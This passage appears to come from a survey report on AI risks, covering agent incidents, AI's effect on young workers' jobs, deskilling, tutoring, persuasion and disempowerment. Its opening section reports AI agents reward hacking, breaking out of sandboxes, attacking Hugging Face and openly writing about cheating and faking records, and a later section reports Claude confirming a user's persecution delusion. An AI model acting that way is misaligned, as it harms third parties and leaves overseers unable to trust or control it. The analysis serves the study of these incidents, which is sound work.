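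### Recklessness, reward hacking or lasting goals

Reward hacking best explains the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had cared only about obtaining the flag, they could have stopped within hours, when they learned how to produce it. They carried on because they expected the scorer to reject it. Recklessness better explains Claude's break-ins, since Claude was looking for the hidden information and shows little sign of worrying about how its work would be marked. The two faults overlap. OpenAI's agents were also reckless about the harm they did to Hugging Face, and Anthropic suspects that reward hacking learned in training is the main reason some of its models exceed the limits of their sandboxes.

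No investigator found evidence that the agents had lasting goals. They sought access, login details and computing power for the test, much as instrumental convergence predicts, but made no apparent effort to keep them afterwards. However, a project can outlast the agent that starts it. The agent that set up OpenAI's main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget, which then coordinated the work of hundreds of others. A group of agents could therefore pursue one aim for a long time even if none had a goal beyond its current task.

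Investigators found no evidence of lasting goals, but this is only moderately reassuring. They studied a few kinds of test over short periods, and an agent with a secret aim would have a reason not to write it down. However, OpenAI's agents wrote openly about cheating and faking their records, which suggests that they did not usually hide their thoughts.

Experiments could separate the explanations better than reading more transcripts. Researchers could restart an agent partway through an incident and tell it that nobody would score the task. If it then stopped cheating, it had probably been trying to get a high score. They could also tell the agent clearly that the target was real and off limits. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 clues that its attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often, as one would expect if it had wrongly assumed it had permission. An agent that carried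 on in both cases would be more worrying. The strongest sign of a lasting goal would be an agent that pursued the same aim across unrelated tasks, even when this lowered its score, and hid this from people.

METR could not run such experiments on the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had withdrawn it, even from its own researchers. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to open investigations into the most serious ones, ideally led by independent researchers, to identify the motives behind them and the training that produced those motives. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to its staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period.

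## Whether AI is already displacing workers

Economists have no record of what AI is doing to jobs like the one that let investigators of the Hugging Face attack read what the agents had done. Companies rarely announce or explain a decision not to hire someone, so economists have to compare the number of people in work with an estimate of how many there would have been without AI. They also want to know whether new kinds of work still make up for the work that machines take over.

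### New work since 1940

*New Frontiers* (Autor et al., 2024) followed American job titles from 1940 to 2018 and found that most people now work in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Someone in 1940 who counted only the jobs that machines were about to take would have been badly wrong about future employment. The finding is less reassuring for the people who lost the old jobs, since the new ones may have gone to younger people in other cities, years later.

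Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, attribute the continued employment and rising wages of earlier periods to how general human abilities are. When a machine took over one task, people could learn another that no machine could do. This pattern might not continue, because new work helps workers only if employers still need people to do it. When shops first sold goods online, they needed people to write product descriptions and answer customers' emails. A shop that goes online today can give many of these tasks to a language model.

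### Counting missing jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept to its 2005–19 trend. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, which helps workers adapt to AI, made the estimate in November 2026. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, because higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

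Chalfant's *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants* reports that RAISE US has funding from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Those backers have little to gain from a report that blames AI for lost jobs, but a group that promotes retraining benefits if the problem looks large.

A gap between employment and its old trend reflects everything that has changed since, so it cannot isolate the effect of AI. Its size also depends on the assumed trend. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs*, which uses data up to February 2026, finds twice as many missing jobs. It counts a somewhat different set of jobs, in information, finance, and professional and business services, and assumes they would have kept growing by 1.9% a year, as they did from 2015 to 2019. Its figures imply about 33.4 million such jobs at the end of 2019 and 34.5 million in February 2026. The table keeps those two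 numbers and changes only the assumed growth rate.

| Assumed yearly growth after 2019 | Jobs expected by February 2026 | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 37.5 million | 3.0 million |
| 1.5% | 36.6 million | 2.1 million |
| 1.0% | 35.5 million | 1.0 million |
| 0.5% | 34.4 million | None |

The American economy grew without a recession from 2015 to 2019, so the trend based on those years is steep. The years from 2005 to 2019 include the financial crisis, which probably helps explain why the November estimate is lower. An ageing population might also have slowed the growth of office jobs after 2019, regardless of any effect from AI.

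Levanon's stronger evidence is the timing. Employment in these sectors had roughly caught up with the trend by late 2022, then fell behind again. If the gap were left over from the pandemic, it should have kept closing. Only 246,000 of the jobs he counts as missing are in information, the sector closest to the technology industry, so a correction in that industry cannot explain most of them.

But AI may have become a factor only late in the process. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), companies realised in 2023 that they had hired too many people, and then learned to manage with fewer. AI did not let them cut further, or lead them to expect that it would, until 2025 and 2026. If this is right, much of the gap would have opened without AI.

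### Young workers on company payrolls

A better method is to compare groups of workers over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that affects them all equally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sort occupations into fifths by how much of the work language models could do or speed up.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. That left their employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment across all ages in the most exposed fifth still grew by about 4%, so there is no sign of mass displacement.

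Occupations exposed to AI might have done badly for other reasons. Critics such as Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder* (Economic Innovation Group, EIG), have raised higher interest rates as a possible cause. The American central bank began raising rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Others blame remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for differences between occupations on both counts. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, at firms with records back to 2018.

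| Adjusted for | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap. However, the measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected offices. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and what remains after all three adjustments could be due to chance.

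Adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. But graduates may instead have had a separate problem, such as disrupted studies during the pandemic, and the payroll data cannot show which explanation is right.

Pandemic over-hiring explains less of the gap. Leaving out technology firms or computing occupations hardly changes the result. Relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the pandemic boom by about November 2022. The other 17 came later, so they are hard to explain as a return to normal.

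The best evidence that AI is involved in the fall in young people's employment comes from records of how people use Claude. Employment fell most in occupations where people mainly have Claude do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where they mainly use it as a helper. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

A more serious doubt is whether firms that use ADP represent the country. The Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows a gap of only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, which is within its margin of error, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and disagree most about education, health and public administration. Young people therefore probably lost ground in exposed office jobs, but the evidence does not support applying the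 19% figure to the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also say that their results are not an estimate of how much of the gap AI caused.

### Graduates in exposed subjects

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper published in September, follows students from their degree into whatever work they find. It therefore includes computing graduates who end up waiting tables, whom a study of programmers would miss. The researchers scored each subject by the jobs its recent graduates held before ChatGPT was released, so later changes in hiring did not affect the scores, and sorted the subjects into ten groups. The data cover about 29% of Americans who earned bachelor's degrees between 2016 and 2024, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美国研究：AI崛起致电脑相关专业起薪缩水*.

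After ChatGPT's release, graduates in the most exposed tenth of subjects became five percentage points less likely to have a job in the quarter after graduation. Their initial earnings fell by 13%, about as much as economists would expect from graduating into a severe recession. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (Gioino, 2026) attributes half of the earnings loss to lower pay within industries and half to moves into other industries, mainly low-paid ones such as restaurants and retail. The differences shrink as graduates gain experience but do not disappear within the period studied.

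These figures are relative to less exposed subjects. If employment fell by eight points among computing graduates and by three among nursing graduates, the method would link five points to exposure. This removes the effect of a slowdown that hits all graduates equally, but not of one confined to software. Computing degrees make up most of the most exposed group, so its graduates were looking for work in an industry that had just hired too many people. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) notes that this group's earnings had begun to weaken before ChatGPT, but also that employment fell by smaller amounts in other exposed groups, which suggests that the problem goes beyond computing. The loss is serious, but computing graduates still earn more than most others early in their careers, as McClure (2026) found in *Graduation Disruption*.

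Lee Tucker, one of the paper's co-authors, had earlier studied industries instead of degrees. *You're (not) Hired* (2026) uses official records that link workers to employers. In the most exposed fifth of industries, compared state by state, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, and held steady in less exposed ones. Tucker estimates that interest-rate policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

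Hiring in these industries dropped almost immediately, which is hard to explain by AI alone, because few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot that was a few months old. Some may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, but technology hiring was also in a slump at the time. The gap in the payroll data kept widening up to 2026, when AI was far more capable, and this is better evidence of an effect than the sudden drop in 2022 and 2023.

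### Studies that find little effect

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, concludes in *Class of 2026* that AI exposure does not appear to be driving the weak job market for young graduates. It notes that in 2017 young graduates were more likely than today to hold jobs that do not need a degree. In a companion analysis, EPI names low hiring across the economy as a major cause. Low hiring would hurt young people most, because they are looking for first jobs, but it does not explain as well why young people in AI-exposed occupations have done worse than other young people, including in jobs that do not need a degree.

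Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll records, the link remained. The disagreement may therefore come from the data, and it is hard to tell which dataset gives the more accurate result.

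Companies that adopted AI increased their workforce by 10.2% over the next two years, and their entry-level staff by even more, according to a study by the finance software company Ramp reported in Semafor's *Debatable*. This counts against the idea that companies buy AI mainly to replace their staff. But a company that is already growing is likely to buy new software and hire people at the same time. It may also grow by taking business from a rival that then cuts jobs, and a study of adopters would miss those losses.

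Unemployment rates can mislead too. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.94 points among the least exposed, according to EIG (2025). This is good evidence against mass layoffs in exposed jobs by that date. But a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and became a waiter counts as employed in an occupation with little exposure. If the restaurant then closes, that graduate adds to unemployment among the least exposed workers.

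### Slower hiring, lower pay and layoffs

Most of the evidence points to slower hiring. Since 2022, young workers in the ADP data have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. Irwin and Brown report that the share hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

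The hiring rate can recover without the lost jobs coming back. Suppose a firm with 100 young employees hires 30 a year, then cuts this to 24. Once its young staff have shrunk to 80, those 24 hires bring the rate back to 30%, although 20 jobs have gone. Tucker similarly found that by early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but on a smaller base of jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, whereas graduates in the most exposed subjects lost 13% of their early earnings. These findings can both be true because the payroll study measures the pay of people who got the exposed jobs, while the graduate study includes those who did not. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of earnings in some exposed professions.

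There is less evidence of layoffs, but Hyman and colleagues (2026) found signs of higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed jobs in California, using unemployment insurance claims. National averages could hide such layoffs if they are concentrated in a few states or companies.

### Why these figures cannot settle the argument about AGI

Taken together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced the hiring of young people in some office jobs, though nobody has measured the reduction well. Such a reduction would be unsurprising whether AGI is a few years away or AI is an ordinary machine that happens to be good at beginners' work. Earlier machines also took over some jobs without making human labour worthless.

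High overall employment does not refute the warnings about AGI. In some economic models of automation, wages hold up until AI can do nearly every task, so the figures could look healthy until shortly before a collapse. The data also lag behind the technology. The graduate study ends with people who graduated in 2024, before companies had agents that could do a day's skilled work without help.

### Measurements that would help

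Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the ideal data would cover every job in the economy, include each worker's age and occupation, and be updated frequently. Even such data would not show what caused a change. Large employers could help by introducing AI agents to their offices in random order and letting economists compare hiring, pay and departures between offices with and without them. Economists would also have to watch competitors and suppliers, in case jobs disappeared there instead.

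The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by age and exposure to AI. If interest rates or the pandemic caused the gap among young workers, it should close as their effects fade. If AI caused it, the gap should eventually appear among older workers too, as agents learn to do work that now takes experience. A recovery among computing graduates alone would prove little. Gioino reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer science fell by 8.4% in the year to spring 2026, so future graduates may find work more easily just because there are fewer of them.

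New work is the hardest thing to measure and the most relevant to AGI. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up* warns that jobs created by new technologies can be hard to capture in standard statistics. Statistical agencies could ask a sample of companies each year which tasks they have added and whether people or AI do them. If people still did most of those tasks five years later, the pattern since 1940 would be continuing. If AI usually took them over within months, and workers who lost their jobs could not find others at similar pay even in a growing economy, that would be strong evidence that AI differs from earlier machines.

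## Whether people are losing skill, judgement and influence

People can keep their jobs and still lose the ability to do them without AI. This matters because AI can be unavailable or wrong, and people may need the skills they are losing to notice its mistakes or to decide what they want it to do. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues classifies risks to human autonomy as "systemic", grouping them with AI's effects on jobs rather than with malfunctions. As with gradual disempowerment, people could lose their autonomy without any AI system malfunctioning.

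### Doctors working without AI again

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 in the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

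Nobody assigned the procedures at random, so the season or a change in the patients may explain part of the fall. For example, doctors may have reserved the AI for the patients most likely to have growths, leaving fewer to find in the others.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies for *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

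| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped.

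However, AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but about 17 months passed between their first and third phases, and improvement from ordinary practice in that time could have hidden a loss. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest decline. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two.

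### Pupils learning with AI

Those doctors had learned their skills before they used AI, but children who grow up with it might never acquire such skills. Two randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026 found no such harm, but their estimates of how much a tutor helps differ. One trial tested Google's Gemini in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils. The plan was to use Gemini in half of the weekly lessons for eight weeks. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Google was testing its own product, and a gain that large would appear by chance about 3% of the time if the tutor had no effect.

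*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils used Khan Academy's online lessons with an AI tutor that coached them instead of giving answers. They gained only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as pupils gain from Khan Academy without AI. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way". In Sierra Leone, teachers led the lessons, which may explain some of the difference in results.

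Most pupils use ordinary chatbots, which will do their homework for them. Stromberg, Lei and Wu tracked 27,000 Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18, about 80% of whom used AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Does AI stop children from learning?*, after six months the users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their average time on an assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. In exams they scored 20% below classmates who had not used AI. The gap was concentrated among users who rushed their homework, and those who spent as long on it as non-users did only slightly worse in exams. The pupils chose whether to use AI, so some who rushed might have fallen behind anyway.

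Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found a similar pattern across 20 studies with strong causal evidence. Students do better while they have AI, but results are mixed when researchers test them without it. Better homework or better work on the job is therefore poor evidence of learning when it was done with AI. A November update covers 52 studies, only five of them on students in American schools.

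### Handing judgement to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of lost judgement. It counts people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for such harm. They used Claude models to rate this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

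The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion that relatives and government agencies were persecuting them. This risk appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. The researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them in about one in 2,100 conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in about one in 5,600. Some people regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying "it wasn't me".

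These rates are low, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. The risk was highest in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The true rate of harm may be higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may not come back and tell it. The ratings are also imprecise. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and one level can be the difference between "moderate" and "severe". The study also doesn't compare Claude with people. Friends encourage foolish suspicions and dictate messages to former partners too, and nobody knows whether Claude does this more often.

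Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. This is a further reason for concern, because a company that trains its models to earn such approval could unintentionally make the problem worse. Among rated conversations, the share with this potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and a change in who sends feedback could explain it.

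### How far AI can change minds

AI can also influence people who have not asked for its judgement. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In conversations about British policy, AI shifted participants' agreement 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI by 21 pence.

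AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters they had coached. Listeners were poor at spotting false claims. They were about as likely to think a persuader had made things up whether few or many of that persuader's claims were false.

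Five to ten months later, AI's influence on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. When the researchers offered people a new chance to donate, the effect on donations had also disappeared.

Everyone in those experiments had agreed to a conversation on a set subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Even a persuasive chatbot will have little effect on people's views if they rarely discuss the relevant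 topics with it.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared in the real world. That fits the eight-week result, though influence in private chats would leave few public traces. A chatbot may also have more influence when a user asks its opinion, since they are then the one raising the subject.

### Whether opinions and ideas grow more alike

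If millions of people consult the same few systems, small shifts in their opinions could add up to a less varied culture. Suppose two people score 20 and 80 on a 100-point scale of support for some policy, and an AI's position is 60. If each moves a quarter of the way towards the AI, they end at 30 and 75, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 45.

In an experiment published in *Science Advances*, 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking with help from an AI, and their views moved towards its position, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*. This happened whether the researchers had set the AI to lean left or right, and warnings about its bias did not help. The experiment shows that writing with AI can pull opinions towards one point, but not that people's prose or ideas have become more alike outside the laboratory.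 People who used chatbots with opposing views could even move apart.

More specific warnings may work better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers told participants before a chat that the AI intended to persuade them, and showed them its instructions. The AI then persuaded them less on all 60 policy issues tested. But someone has to know about the intent and disclose it, and an AI can have a bias that nobody intended.

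### When papers outrun understanding

Theoretical computer scientists already have to deal with research that its authors may not understand. According to STOC, a leading conference in the field, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without knowing the area or why the problem matters. The result may be correct, but its authors cannot answer questions about it or say what to study next.

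For its 2027 meeting, STOC limited each author to five submissions and made papers and their authors' names public. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Every paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. AI may help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The previous two meetings each drew about 800 submissions, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. STOC's public list has 1,665. The limit has not kept numbers within that range, though there might have been more papers without it. The video is the more interesting experiment because it tests understanding separately from results. The test is not strict, because an author could rehearse an explanation written by AI and reviewers do not have to watch the video. Even so, the committee noticed the problem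 and changed its rules within one annual cycle, which is evidence against the idea that institutions will let such problems develop without responding.

### When a lost skill becomes decline

People have worried about this kind of loss before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will make people forgetful. The king was partly right, since few people now learn long poems by heart, but writing let people keep and compare far more than anyone could remember. Calculators made long division less useful, but shopkeepers could still run their shops.

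*Who's in Charge?* counts the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less able to get where they want to go.

By that standard, AI resembles a calculator in only some kinds of work. A doctor who no longer works out doses by hand has lost little if a machine does it reliably, but one who can no longer tell a growth from a harmless fold has lost the skill needed to check the machine. A rough estimate catches most mistakes made with a calculator, whereas listeners in Hackenburg's study could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Unlike a calculator's output, an AI's can also favour one side of an issue such as the death penalty.

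Individuals can lose skills without weakening a civilisation. Hardly anyone can make a computer chip, and society manages because enough specialists can. It would count as decline if too few people could find and correct mistakes in the systems everyone depended on, and nobody could train more such people in time. No study has found this yet, but it could develop slowly, because today's beginners would become the experts of 2045, and AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some office jobs.

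### Early signs of lost influence

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may lock in useless measures and those that wait for proof may leave society exposed. Indicators would help most if people agreed in advance what result would make them act.

Hospitals and other employers could regularly test staff without AI, and put known errors into the AI's output to see how many the staff catch. A falling catch rate would give warning before an accident, because people can keep the formal power to overrule a machine long after they have stopped using that power.

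Researchers can also measure dependence by taking AI away. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad* describes a 2026 trial in which 625 American ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants, some for 14 days and the rest for one. The longer break did not detectably change daily working time. It left people slightly less lonely, and some asked other people for help with tasks they used to give to AI. These users could evidently cope without AI, but anyone who could not would have been unlikely to volunteer. Government offices could run similar drills and record which tasks no staff could still do.

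Audits of real accounts could track political influence. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes how Princeton researchers had 167 people in five states put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts a week after the midterms. When people stated a priority and asked whom they should have voted for, ChatGPT named a candidate as a better match in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576 before the election. The researchers also had two AI models rate the answers for partisan slant. Repeated audits of several companies' chatbots could show whether their advice was moving in the same direction, and surveys could show whether users' opinions followed.

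The time people take to regain a lost skill may be the most useful measure of whether the loss is still reversible. If doctors regain their unaided skill within weeks of giving up AI, a hospital can reasonably let them rely on it. If recovery takes longer with each new group of doctors, hospitals would need to bring back unaided training while they still have staff who learned without AI and can teach those skills.
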